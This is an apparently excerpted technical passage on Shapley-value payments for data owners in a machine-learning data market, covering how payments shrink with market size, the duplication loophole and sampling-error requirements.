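The sum of fractions comes from averaging over coalition sizes. When owner i joins k others, its data make up roughly nᵢ/(k × n̄) of the pool, and the effect of adding them is that share times cᵢ. The payment therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to (log I)/I as the number of owners, I, grows. An owner with twice the average amount of data and a cᵢ of 10 points would get about 1.04 points in a market of 100 owners and 0.15 in a market of 1,000.

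Efficiency makes the average payment in this model equal to the total worth divided by I, so it shrinks faster than the individual payments in the formula. This is possible because cᵢ, weighted by dataset size, averages 0 over the population. Owners whose data improve the mix have positive values, and owners whose data make it worse have negative ones. In a very large market, exact Shapley payments would therefore require charging many owners to pay the others. Raising negative payments to 0 would break both efficiency and linearity.

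The model assumes that utility varies smoothly with the mix of data and doesn't depend on the amount, so adding more data with the same mix never helps. This is unrealistic for small training sets and more plausible for very large ones. An owner with a positive cᵢ could also roughly double its payment by including every record twice, without opening a second account, because nᵢ counts copies.

Small payments are also hard to estimate. An error of 0.1 points might be acceptable for a payment of 1.04 points but not for one of 0.15. The error becomes negligible relative to the payment if the number of sampled arrival orders grows faster than I²/(log I)². This is about 21,000 for I = 1,000 owners, and measuring a single owner's contribution in each order requires two trained models. Fewer orders may be enough, because this guarantee allows for the largest possible variation in the owner's contributions.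 Tamine and colleagues also prove that, for a method that samples each coalition size separately, the relative error shrinks to 0 as the market grows. In simulations with up to 3,500 owners, the estimates came steadily closer to the formula as the market grew, but the utility was a simple function of the data's average and required no model training.
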